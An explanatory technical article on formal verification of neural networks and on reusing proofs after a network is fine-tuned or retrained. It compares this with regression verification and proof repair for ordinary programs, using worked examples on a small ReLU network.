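# Reusing verification results after a neural network is retrained or fine-tuned

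## What does a verification result for a neural network consist of?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in a stated region. Testing can't establish this because it checks inputs one at a time, and even a small region holds far more inputs than anyone could try. Researchers have applied verification to networks that classify images, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and estimate how long a machine part will last. Each proof is about a network with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often change the weights after the proof is complete, and the old proof then no longer applies as it stands. A new proof can take days in hard cases, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse some of the earlier work. The parts they can reuse depend on what a verifier computes to reach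 its answer.

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with weight matrix W and biases b therefore turns x into ReLU(Wx + b). The final layer usually leaves out the ReLU. The architecture of a network is its layout: the kinds of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the connections between them. Two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight. (Biases count as weights from here on.)

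Take a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = 3 − h1 − h2

A specification requires every input in a given region to produce an output in a given safe set. Like most work in the field, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on safe sets defined by linear inequalities on the outputs. For the small network, let x1 and x2 each range over [0, 1]. Property A requires y to be at least −0.5 throughout that region, and property B requires y to be at least 0.5.

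The most studied specification is local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines a classifier as locally robust at a sample x0 with correct class c if it outputs c for every input within a distance ε of x0. If ε limits the change to each pixel separately, the region is a box around the image. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the safe set is defined by one linear inequality per rival class, each requiring the score of c to exceed the rival's.

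The margin is the distance between the worst output in the region and the limit set by the specification. The worst output of the small network is y = 1, which occurs, for instance, at x1 = x2 = 1. Property A therefore holds with a margin of 1.5 and property B with a margin of 0.5. On a real network, nobody knows the worst output in advance, so a verifier has to bound it.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the specification or finds a counterexample, an input in the region whose output is unsafe. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), and every known complete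 method can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

### Bound propagation

Most verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's values. In the simplest version, these ranges are intervals. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest value. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, if the inputs lie between l and u, the sums lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones. The ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to zero.

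On the small network, x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so h1 lies in [0, 2]. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1]. The output is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. This proves property A but leaves property B open, because a lower bound of 0 allows outputs both above and below 0.5.

The computed ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, which makes the analysis sound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general rule that if an over-approximation of the network's behaviour satisfies a property, the true network satisfies it too. However, over-approximation loses precision. In the example, h1 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h2 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and adds two extremes that never occur together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the same loss with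 the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 for inputs in [−1, 1]. The true range of the sum is [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. The error compounds with depth. When they substituted intervals for tighter bounds in part of a calculation, the final bounds moved by up to 5.64 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 on one with six.

The tighter bounds came from CROWN, a method that carries linear functions of the original input through the network instead of numbers. A neuron is stable if its computed input range stays on one side of zero. Its ReLU then either passes its input along or outputs zero throughout the region, and both are linear. Unstable neurons are harder to handle because their range contains both negative and positive values, so the ReLU is not linear over it. For an unstable neuron with input t between l and u, CROWN bounds the ReLU from above with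 the line u(t − l)/(u − l) and from below with a line λt, where the slope λ is between 0 and 1.

In the small network, h1 is stable and h2 is unstable. The upper line gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so y ≥ 2.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.5. Linear bounds therefore prove property B, but with no margin, so a slight change in the weights or a rounding error can make the proof fail.

### Branch and bound

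When the bounds are too loose to decide a specification, a complete verifier uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. With ReLU splitting, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one in which the neuron's input is at least zero and one in which it is negative. The neuron is linear in both, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

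For property B the neuron to split is h2, which means splitting on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is 0. Since h1 is at most 2, y is at least 1.
- If x1 − x2 is zero or positive, h2 equals x1 − x2, and y = 3 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 3 − 2·x1, which is at least 1.

Both cases give y ≥ 1, so property B holds. The second case needs linear expressions as well as the split, because plain intervals do not capture the cancellation of x2 and would still add 2 and 1.

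On a larger network, the verifier repeats this procedure. It bounds a subproblem and drops it if the bound is enough to prove the property. Otherwise, the analysis may produce a candidate counterexample. The search ends if the counterexample is genuine, but if it is an artefact of the approximation, the verifier splits again. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and the number the verifier must check depends heavily on the heuristic that chooses the next neuron. Ugare and colleagues give an example with four ReLUs, where a full enumeration would have 16 cases. Their search finishes with five, after four splits and nine rounds of bounding. Verifiers can also split the input region itself, typically by halving the range of one input. This works well for a controller with five inputs but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

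### What a run leaves behind

A verifier returns at least a verdict. If the specification is false, it also returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A verdict of "proved" usually comes with no comparable evidence. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers, requires counterexamples but not yet proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list proofs as a longer-term goal.

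Until then, a verdict alone is only as trustworthy as the software that produced it. The organisers counted one answer from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track. Many verifiers also use exact real arithmetic in their calculations, while computers round numbers when they run networks, so a specification that holds narrowly in exact arithmetic can fail in execution.

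Bound propagation also produces a range for every neuron. Most tools discard these ranges, but a tool that saved them would have a certificate, which is stored evidence for rechecking the proof without repeating the search. For property A, the certificate is just the ranges [0, 2] for h1 and [0, 1] for h2. The checker confirms that each range follows from the layer before it and that 3 − 2 − 1 is above −0.5. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe a related use of saved bounds. A verifier widens the ranges at a middle layer for as long as it can still prove that the rest of the network gives a safe output, then saves the resulting box of ranges as a proof template. Any later query whose ranges at that layer fit inside the box needs no further verification.

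Branch and bound adds a record of its splits, which Ugare and colleagues call a specification tree. The root stands for the original problem, each branch for an assumption about one neuron, and each leaf for a case that bound propagation settled. The tree for property B has one split, on h2, and two leaves. It contains only the names of neurons, not weights or bounds, so it doesn't prove the property by itself, and a verifier still has to bound each leaf. For the same reason, it can be used with any network that has the same architecture, and Ugare and colleagues use it to start the search on an updated version.

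A search can also produce learned conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that bound propagation has ruled out. The verifier can save these and skip them in later searches. Elsaleh and colleagues used saved conflicts to speed up sequences of related queries by a factor of up to 1.9. Their guarantee covers only queries on the same network whose input region and set of forbidden outputs are no larger than before. Conflicts depend on the network's weights, and the method provides no way to carry them over when those weights change.

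### The size of network that verifiers handle

The 2026 competition included networks with about 100 parameters and one with 138 million, the image classifier VGGNet16. The best tools combined bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet16, but some of these let only a single pixel vary, so judging by parameter count alone overstates what the tools can do. The size of the input region, the way the network was trained and the kinds of layers affect how hard a network is to verify as much as its parameter count does.

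Verifying small controllers is now routine. Three tools solved all 186 cases on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, under a limit of 116 seconds per case; the original runs on these problems took from seconds to days. Image classifiers remain harder to verify, even when their developers train them for provable robustness. Before the contest, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness specifications for six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per specification. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the specifications overall and on 14% of those for the worst network.

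Verification is much less advanced for transformers, the architecture behind language models. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of the cases. Another tool, ACT, reported settling 100%, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so wrongly reported proofs would be hard to detect. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to self-attention, which multiplies varying quantities together and passes them through the softmax function.

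Researchers verify components of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a specialised method that certified 47.9% of its queries about attention in GPT-2's second layer, for perturbations of size 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, before the verifier stores any bounds.

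### The ways a network changes

Ugare and colleagues list fine-tuning, repair, quantization and pruning among the reasons developers modify deployed networks, and observe that most updates change weights in one or more layers. The main kinds of update differ in how many weights they change and whether they preserve the architecture.

| Update | What the developer does | Weights that change | Architecture |
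|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains further from the existing weights | Potentially all | Same |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | Trains only the output layer | Output layer only | Same, unless a new task needs a different number of outputs |
| Low-rank adapter | Trains a compact correction to chosen weight matrices | Potentially every entry of those matrices | Same once the correction is merged in |
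| Retraining from scratch | Trains again from new random weights | All | Same if the developer keeps it |
| Quantization | Stores weights with fewer bits | Nearly all, each by a small rounding error | Same if only the weights are rounded |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole neurons | The removed ones, which become zero | Same for single weights, smaller for neurons |
| Repair | Corrects the network on known faulty inputs while preserving its behaviour elsewhere | A few or many, depending on the method | Usually the same |

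The small network has nine weights: four into the hidden neurons, two hidden biases (both zero), and three in the output layer (3, −1 and −1). Last-layer fine-tuning can change only the three in the output layer, while full fine-tuning can change all nine.

Low-rank adapters, which Ladner and Althoff describe as typical for fine-tuning language models, can change every entry of a weight matrix even though they have few trainable numbers. The developer freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give the new matrix W + BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix (768 is the width of GPT-2), an adapter of rank 8 has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in W.

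With quantization, the developer knows in advance the most that any weight can change. Rounding a weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels moves it by at most half the spacing, as long as the levels span the range of the weights. Fine-tuning has no such limit unless the developer sets one.

Retraining from scratch can change which neuron computes what, even if the architecture stays the same. A second training run on the small network might end with x1 − x2 in the first hidden neuron and x1 + x2 in the second. The output would be the same for every input, but the old specification tree for property B splits on the second neuron, which would now be stable, so the split would achieve nothing.

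## How do program verifiers reuse proofs when the code changes?

Researchers studied proof reuse for ordinary programs before they studied it for neural networks. A program verifier usually tries to prove that no input can make an assertion fail, where an assertion is a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches a particular line. If the code has loops, the verifier also needs invariants, conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. It may also need preconditions, which restrict the inputs that a function's callers can supply. Verifiers can find some of these automatically, but people often have to write the rest, so a proof can take a lot of human work as well as computer time.

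The most direct way to reuse a proof is to show that an edit didn't change the program's behaviour. If the old version satisfies a specification and the new version returns the same output for every input, the new version satisfies it too. Regression verification means proving that two similar versions of a program are equivalent in this way. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, modelled the idea on regression testing, in which developers run the new version on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the old ones. Regression testing is popular because it doesn't require a formal specification, and most programmers never write one beyond simple assertions. Regression verification doesn't require one either, and it covers every input, not just the stored ones.

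### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Recursion and loops are the main obstacle, since a verifier can't step through an unlimited number of calls. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, gave a rule that avoids this. It proves partial equivalence, which means that whenever both versions finish on the same input, they return the same output. The procedure has three steps, after a preliminary pass that rewrites every loop as a recursive function:

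1. Match each function in the old version with one in the new version that takes and returns the same number and types of values.
2. In both bodies, replace every function call with a call to an uninterpreted function, using the same one for both members of a matched pair. The verifier knows nothing about an uninterpreted function except that equal inputs give equal outputs.
3. Prove that the two resulting bodies return equal outputs on equal inputs.

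If the third step succeeds for every matched pair, all the pairs are partially equivalent.

The second step can assume that the inner calls agree without making the proof circular, because the proof that the functions agree is by induction on how deeply the calls are nested. When a run makes no further calls, the third step compares the bodies directly. When calls are nested k + 1 deep, the inner calls are nested at most k deep, so the previous stage of the induction has already shown that they agree.

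One of Godlin and Strichman's examples is a function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, written in two ways:

- gcd1(a, b) returns a if b is 0. Otherwise it returns gcd1(b, a mod b).
- gcd2(x, y) first copies x into z. If y is greater than 0, it replaces z with gcd2(y, z mod y). It then returns z.

An uninterpreted function U replaces both recursive calls, and the two versions receive the same non-negative inputs, so a = x and b = y. If b is 0, both versions return a. If b is positive, the first returns U(b, a mod b) and the second returns U(y, x mod y), which are equal because their arguments are equal. The outputs agree in both cases, so the two versions are partially equivalent by the rule. The restriction to non-negative inputs matters because with b = −1, the first version would make a recursive call while the second would return a immediately.

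The proof doesn't use the fact that these functions compute a greatest common divisor, and nobody had to specify their result. Nobody had to find an invariant for the recursion either, because "the two calls agree" served as the invariant. The proof also reduced a question about runs of any length to a comparison of two short pieces of code without loops or calls, which existing tools can decide automatically.

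Partial equivalence does not cover whether a program finishes. A new version that always ran forever would be partially equivalent to any old version. Godlin and Strichman therefore added a second rule for mutual termination, which means that one version finishes exactly when the other does. The rule requires matched functions to make matched calls under the same conditions and with the same arguments. The two gcd functions pass because "b is not 0" and "y is greater than 0" are equivalent for non-negative inputs.

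### Why the effort follows the size of the change

A tool applies the rule to a whole program one pair of functions at a time. *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) describes how the tool RVT does this for C programs. RVT begins with functions that call no others and works upwards through their callers. In Veitsman's example, the old version has six functions and the new one has seven. Two functions have identical text in both versions, so RVT marks them as equal without further work. The extra function has no counterpart, so RVT copies its body into the function that calls it. RVT then compares the remaining pairs, replacing calls to functions already proved equal with uninterpreted functions, until it reaches the top of the program.

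Each comparison involves only two function bodies, however large the rest of the program is. Unchanged functions at the bottom of the call graph take almost no work to check, and checking their callers does not require analyzing their bodies. Godlin and Strichman (2013), in *Regression verification*, give this decomposition as one reason why proving equivalence can be easier than proving a functional specification, although both problems are undecidable in general.

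The saving depends on proving that the changed functions are equivalent to their old versions. If a function behaves differently after the change, the tool can no longer replace calls to it with a shared uninterpreted function. Strichman and Godlin noted that this affects every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. A one-line change in a widely used function can therefore force the tool to re-examine much of the program.

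Small edits can also make the rule fail even when the two versions are equivalent. Suppose one factorial function stops at n = 1 and another stops at n = 0. For the input 1, the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 · U(0). Since U(0) could have any value, the verifier can't prove the results equal. A similar problem arises if one version of a sum adds two terms per call and the other adds one, because the recursive calls then have different arguments. Strichman and Veitsman, in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, handle such cases by checking the stopping cases separately and expanding the slower recursion until both versions advance by the same amount per call.

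Uninterpreted functions can hide facts the verifier needs, even without recursion. *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries* (Backes, Person and colleagues) gives the example of a function that takes a number divisible by 4, adds 4, and calls a helper to test whether the result is even. A developer changes the function to add 2 instead. The answer is still always "yes", but the verifier treats the helper as an uninterpreted function U, so it has to compare U(v + 4) with U(v + 2) and reports a possible difference. The method is therefore incomplete, though it is sound.

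Backes and colleagues instead look for statements a change can affect. A statement is affected if an affected statement controls whether it runs, or if it reads a variable that an affected statement writes. Their analysis applies these rules until it finds no more statements, then adds the earlier conditions and assignments that the affected ones depend on. It compares only the behaviour these statements produce. They proved that this comparison gives the same result as comparing the full programs, up to a fixed limit on the depth of loops and recursion.

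*Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014) goes beyond equality between matched calls by using coupling predicates, which relate the variables of the two versions as both run. In one example, the old function g1(n) adds the integers from 1 to n, and the new function g2(n, s) carries a running total s to use less memory. The two functions take different numbers of inputs, so their calls don't match as Godlin and Strichman's rule requires. But the relation g1(n) + s = g2(n, s) holds at every step, and setting s to 0 gives the equality the developer wants. A solver found this relation automatically in about three seconds, without needing the formula n(n + 1)/2, even though both functions compute it. The relation only describes how the versions differ, so it can stay simple when the functions themselves are complicated.

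### Proving that a new version adds no new failures

Most edits are meant to change behaviour. Lahiri observes in *Differential program verification* that whole functions rarely stay equivalent after a bug fix or a new feature, and often don't after refactoring either. A weaker claim than equivalence is usually enough for developers, who mainly want to know whether an edit has broken something that worked before.

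*Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) turned this into a proof problem. A new version has a differential error if some input passes all the assertions in the old version but fails one in the new version. If no such input exists, the new version is correct relative to the old one. The paper's tool builds a combined program that runs both versions from the same starting state and ends by asserting that if the old version passed, so did the new one. An ordinary program verifier can then check it.

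One of their examples is a C function that copies text from one memory buffer to another. Its loop continues while the source character is not zero and the number of characters copied is below a limit. The old version tests the source character first, and the new version tests the limit first. C skips the second test if the first one fails, so with a limit of 0, the old version still reads from the source buffer once, while the new version doesn't read from it.

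To prove the new version safe on its own, someone would have to specify the length of each buffer, write preconditions linking those lengths to the size argument, and supply a loop invariant that keeps every access within bounds. The relative proof needs none of this, because it only has to show that the new version never accesses a memory location that the old version didn't. The tool places the assertion Valid(p) before each access to a location p and leaves Valid undefined. When Lahiri and colleagues checked the versions in the opposite direction, the verifier found the bug. With a size of 0, the old code reads an address that the new code doesn't.

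The combined program still needs invariants, but these are simple relations between matching variables. The tool lists candidates such as i1 = i2 or i1 ≤ i2, then removes any that it can't prove from the others, repeating this until it can prove all that remain. On seven small examples, most of them pairs of buggy and corrected code from real software, these relations were enough for six. The seventh needed one extra condition, that a loop index never decreases.

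Lahiri and colleagues also measured how many warnings the method removes by checking 127 versions of seven C programs for uses of null pointers. Checking each new version alone produced warnings in 110 of them. The sound form of the differential check reduced that number to 50, and a form that assumed all called functions behaved as before reduced it to 22. The researchers confirmed that two of the warnings were bugs introduced by the edits. The experiment expanded each loop only twice, so even the sound form didn't cover runs with more iterations.

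A new version that passes a relative correctness check can also still fail on inputs where the old version failed. The method is therefore useful for controlling the effects of an edit, but it can establish that the new version is safe only if an earlier proof has shown that the old version is safe.

Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Verification Modulo Versions*, avoid comparing whole programs. Their tool extracts conditions from the old version, stores them, and inserts them as assumptions into the new one. The conditions concern values that come from outside the code under analysis, such as the result of a call to an unknown function g. They come in two types, which support different conclusions:

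- A sufficient condition guarantees that the old version passes. Suppose the old code stores the result of g in y and may later assert that y is positive. The condition y > 0 is then sufficient. If the new code subtracts 2 from y before the same assertion, y > 0 no longer guarantees success, and the tool reports a regression.
- A necessary condition holds in every successful run of the old version. If the new version passes all its assertions under that condition, it is correct relative to the old version. For example, suppose y > 0 is necessary and the new code asserts y > 0 for odd values and y > 1 for even ones. Both assertions hold, because the smallest positive even number is 2.

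Many commercial analysers try to hide old warnings by matching line numbers and text. Logozzo and colleagues point out that if a developer inserts a faulty assertion on the line where an old warning used to be, such a tool may hide the new fault and report the old one again. Their method stores conditions that describe behaviour, so it doesn't depend on line numbers. Its simplest form only has to match the names of called functions and the points where execution enters the code. With necessary conditions, it removed 72.6% of the warnings on the three largest projects in an open-source C# code base.

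### Reusing intermediate results

A verifier can also save part of its earlier work, such as loop invariants, and try it on the new version without first proving anything about how the versions relate. But as Lahiri and colleagues note, carrying over unaffected invariants only works if the verifier produced no false warnings on the old version, which is hard to achieve for a large program.

Some verifiers can reuse the precision of an abstraction, which is the list of facts they track about a program, such as whether i is less than n. They ignore other details. A verifier often starts with a short list and adds to it whenever it finds a counterexample that the real program can't produce. The final list may also suit the next version of the program, and starting with it lets the verifier skip the work of building it again. A poor list wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the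 verifier still has to prove the assertion for the new code. Reusing specification trees for neural networks, as Ugare and colleagues do, is safe for the same reason.

Verifiers commonly turn questions about code into logical formulas for a solver, and they can also save the solver's answer to each formula. The answer depends only on the formula, so it remains valid if exactly the same formula appears again, even in rewritten code.

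### Analysing every change to a large code base

Industrial code bases are so large that verifiers need to reuse proofs in practice. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) uses the title phrase for formal analysis that keeps up with a changing code base and fits into the way developers already work. One example is Infer, an analyser that Facebook runs on proposed code changes.

Infer relies on compositional analysis, which *Moving Fast with Software Verification* defines as computing the result for a program from the results for its parts. Infer writes a summary of each procedure that states what the procedure requires from its callers and what it guarantees. When Infer reaches a call, it uses the summary instead of analysing the procedure's body again. After an edit, it can in principle recompute the summaries of the affected procedures and keep the rest. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*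 (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that analyses of this depth can handle code bases of 100 million lines.

Speed matters partly because it affects whether developers act on warnings. O'Hearn's keynote slides, *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, describe a 2014 comparison in which developers fixed about 70% of the problems Infer reported during code review, but almost none when the same analysis ran in batches after changes had entered the code base. Infer usually lists likely bugs rather than proving that none remain, so the comparison shows the value of quick results more than the strength of any guarantee.

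The gains from incremental analysis had long been more theoretical than practical, according to the abstract of a 2023 talk on Infer at PLDI, a programming-languages conference. The difficulties included reliably identifying which procedures a change affects, storing and delivering summaries fast enough at scale, and avoiding unstable results.

Another option is to rerun the whole proof after each change. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describe proofs about the cryptographic code in s2n, a library that Amazon Web Services uses to secure network connections. An automated system reruns the proofs on every edit and blocks incorrect code from entering production. The proofs need careful design at first, but they often still work unchanged after the code is edited. This saves little computer time, but it spares people from redesigning the proof, and their time may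 be scarcer.

### Proof repair in proof assistants

Human effort is highest in proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. A person writes a definition, states a theorem about it and guides the software through the proof, often with a script of commands called tactics. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks the result. If someone later changes the definition, the script may stop working even though the theorem is still true.

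A list type can be defined with two constructors, which are the basic ways to build a value. One gives the empty list, and the other adds an item to the front of an existing list. A theorem states that joining two lists gives a list whose length is the sum of their lengths. The usual proof is by induction, with one case per constructor. If a developer lists the constructors in the opposite order, the proof assistant also presents the cases in the opposite order, and a script written for the original order applies each argument to the wrong case. Renaming a lemma breaks every script that mentions the old name, and changing how a function computes can produce a goal that the script's next command doesn't fit.

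A proof repair tool changes the old proof to fit the new definitions. Talia Ringer and colleagues developed a method that applies when the old and new types are equivalent, meaning that functions can convert values of each type to the other, and converting a value there and back returns the original. For the reordered list, the conversion matches each constructor with its counterpart.

Their tool for Coq works on the proof term, the complete formal object that the kernel checks, instead of the tactic script. It replaces each old constructor with the corresponding expression in the new type, and each use of the old induction principle with an equivalent principle for the new type. The repaired proof refers only to the new type, so developers can delete the old definition. The tool can then translate the term back into a suggested tactic script for developers to maintain.

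Equivalent types can differ by much more than the order of their constructors. For example, natural numbers have a unary form, built by repeatedly adding 1 to 0, and a binary form, built from digits. Unary numbers come with induction from n to n + 1, but the constructors of binary numbers follow their digits, so the tool needs a version of that induction principle for binary numbers before it can transfer a proof. Some equations that hold by direct computation in unary also need a separate proof in binary. The tool uses the equivalence to translate, but someone may still have to prove these extra facts.

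Other changes leave gaps that translation can't fill. If a developer adds a third constructor with new behaviour, the old proof doesn't cover that case, and the theorem may now be false. Language models can propose new steps. In a typical setup, the model receives the failed proof and the error message, suggests a revision and tries again if the checker rejects it. The result is sound even if the model is unreliable, because only the checker can accept a proof. But the checker doesn't confirm that a revised definition or theorem still means what the developer intended.

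### A dependency graph for designs that an agent revises

*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, October 2026) combines language-model revisions with proof reuse. Its system, Formulaic, designs computer chips together with the software that runs on them. A language-model agent writes a template, which describes a family of possible designs and the conditions under which they are correct. A verifier then tries to prove the template correct for the whole family. If it finds a counterexample, the agent repairs the template. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the template remains unproved, and the agent can't add the missing statement as an assumption.

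Formulaic stores its definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs in a dependency graph, which links each item to the items it relies on. After an edit, the system rechecks everything that changed and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. It rechecks the facts behind a statement before the statement itself. It keeps all the other proofs.

Ding and Shang tested this on matrix multiplication, which they refined in five steps from the mathematical formula towards the hardware. The first step divides up the sums, and later steps assign storage, schedule data transfers, rotate data through buffers and share hardware resources. Each step adds conditions, such as the requirement that no transfer overwrites a value before its last use, and leaves the earlier proofs valid. By the fifth step, a full check needed 92 solver queries, while a check that reused earlier proofs needed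 27 and ran 2.51 times as fast. At the first step there was nothing to reuse, and the bookkeeping for reuse made the check slightly slower.

The researchers wrote that five-step chain by hand, and it suits reuse particularly well because every new step rests on unchanged ones. Real edits by the agent gave smaller savings:

| Sequence of checks | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
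| Five refinement steps, written by hand | 0.96 s | 0.38 s | 2.51× |
| Seven revisions proposed by the agent | 10.74 s | 8.56 s | 1.25× |
| A full history of 59 program versions | 83.04 s | 72.17 s | 1.15× |

In the agent's revisions, a typical edit invalidated one large item in the graph describing the program's meaning. Keeping the unaffected items reduced the time for the seven revisions only from 10.74 to 10.56 seconds. Nearly all the remaining saving came from storing answers to individual solver queries, because many queries inside the invalidated item were unchanged. Across the full history, the checker proved 45 versions and left 14 unresolved. Its proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding when the program runs. The times exclude the agent's work and program compilation, so the saving across the whole design process would be smaller.

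Ding and Shang also prove that some edits need no new proof of correctness. If a revision only tightens the constraints on a design, every design it allows was already allowed, so the old proof still applies. This holds only if the allowed inputs, the program's meaning and the assumptions about its environment stay the same. Elsaleh and colleagues' learned conflicts remain valid under a similar condition.

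### The conditions for reuse

These methods save the most work when edits are local. Trostanetski, Grumberg and Kroening (2017) note in *Modular Demand-Driven Analysis of Semantic Difference for Program Versions* that changes to a program's text are often small and confined to one place. A verifier can then skip many functions. The number of changed lines is only a rough guide to the remaining work, since a short edit can alter the behaviour of every caller. Developers can keep edits small by verifying more often, but then they repeat the fixed overhead of a comparison more often too. Strichman and Godlin left the best interval between checks as an open problem. Full fine-tuning of a neural network can change every layer, leaving none for a verifier to skip.

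Interfaces must also stay stable enough for a tool to match parts of one version with parts of another. Godlin and Strichman's rule requires functions with matching inputs and outputs, though a tool can sometimes remove a mismatch by copying one function's body into another. Logozzo and colleagues' method requires only matching entry points and the names of called functions. Ringer and colleagues' method allows the type to change but requires an explicit conversion between the old and new types. Matching by name or position is useful only if the matched parts still have related behaviour.

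Finally, the tool has to track what each result depends on. Ding and Shang's guarantee that retained proofs remain valid holds only if the dependency graph is complete. If a proof relies on the size of a buffer but the graph doesn't link the two, the system would keep the proof after someone reduces the buffer, even though it no longer applies. Such dependencies can be hidden in global variables, or in pointers that give two functions access to the same memory. An analysis can guard against this by treating every possible dependency as real, but the tool will then recheck some results that the edit didn't affect.

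## Why does retraining a neural network invalidate its earlier guarantees?

After a network is retrained, the old proof still holds for the old weights, but it doesn't cover the new weights that the developer wants to deploy. The conditions that let program verifiers reuse proofs, such as local edits and stable interfaces, rarely hold for a trained network.

### What can happen to a verified property

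People may say that a guarantee has "broken" when the stored proof no longer passes its check, when the property still holds but needs a new proof, or when the property has become false. A failed check doesn't show whether the property is true.

In the small network from earlier, suppose an update multiplies the six connection weights by 1.1 and leaves the three biases alone. The first hidden neuron can now reach 2.2, which is outside its stored range of [0, 2], so the certificate for property A (y is at least −0.5) fails. Recomputing the intervals doesn't prove the property either, because they give only y ≥ 3 − 1.1·2.2 − 1.1·1.1 = −0.63. The property still holds, however, because the lowest output, which is still at x1 = x2 = 1, is y = 3 − 1.1·2.2 = 0.58.

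Property B (y is at least 0.5) is also still true, but linear bounds can no longer prove it. They used to give exactly 0.5 and now give −0.025. Splitting on h2 still works:

- If x1 − x2 is negative, y = 3 − 1.21·(x1 + x2), which is at least 0.58.
- If x1 − x2 is zero or positive, y = 3 − 2.42·x1, which is also at least 0.58.

If the update multiplies the weights by 1.2 instead, the output at x1 = x2 = 1 falls to 3 − 1.2·2.4 = 0.12. Property A still holds, but property B is now false, so no proof method can restore its guarantee.

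An incomplete verifier can't always distinguish these cases. The linear lower bound is −0.025 after scaling by 1.1 and −0.6 after scaling by 1.2. Both are below 0.5, so a tool that used only linear bounds would return "unknown" each time, although B is true in one case and false in the other. Counting each failed proof as a lost property will therefore overstate how many properties were lost.

### Why training disturbs the proof

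Networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates a loss, which measures the network's error on those examples. It then calculates the loss's derivative with respect to each weight, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In basic gradient descent, a weight stays the same only if its derivative is exactly zero, for example because the neuron it feeds outputs zero on the whole batch.

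Suppose a developer fine-tunes the original small network on one new example, with input (1, 0.5) and target output 0.5. The network currently outputs 1 there. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is 0.12, a single step changes all nine weights:

- h1 = ReLU(1.06·x1 + 1.03·x2 + 0.06)
- h2 = ReLU(1.06·x1 − 0.97·x2 + 0.06)
- y = 2.94 − 1.09·h1 − 1.03·h2

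The output for the new example is now 0.504, very close to the target of 0.5. But at (1, 1), which wasn't in the training data, the output has dropped from 1 to 0.442. One step has made property B false, even though the target was consistent with it.

This can happen because the loss measures only the error at one input, while property B covers every input in the square. Good performance after training is therefore weak evidence that a property holds. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained over 250 navigation agents on each of two tasks. The five best agents in a simple grid world had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet for each one, a verifier found inputs on which it would behave unsafely.

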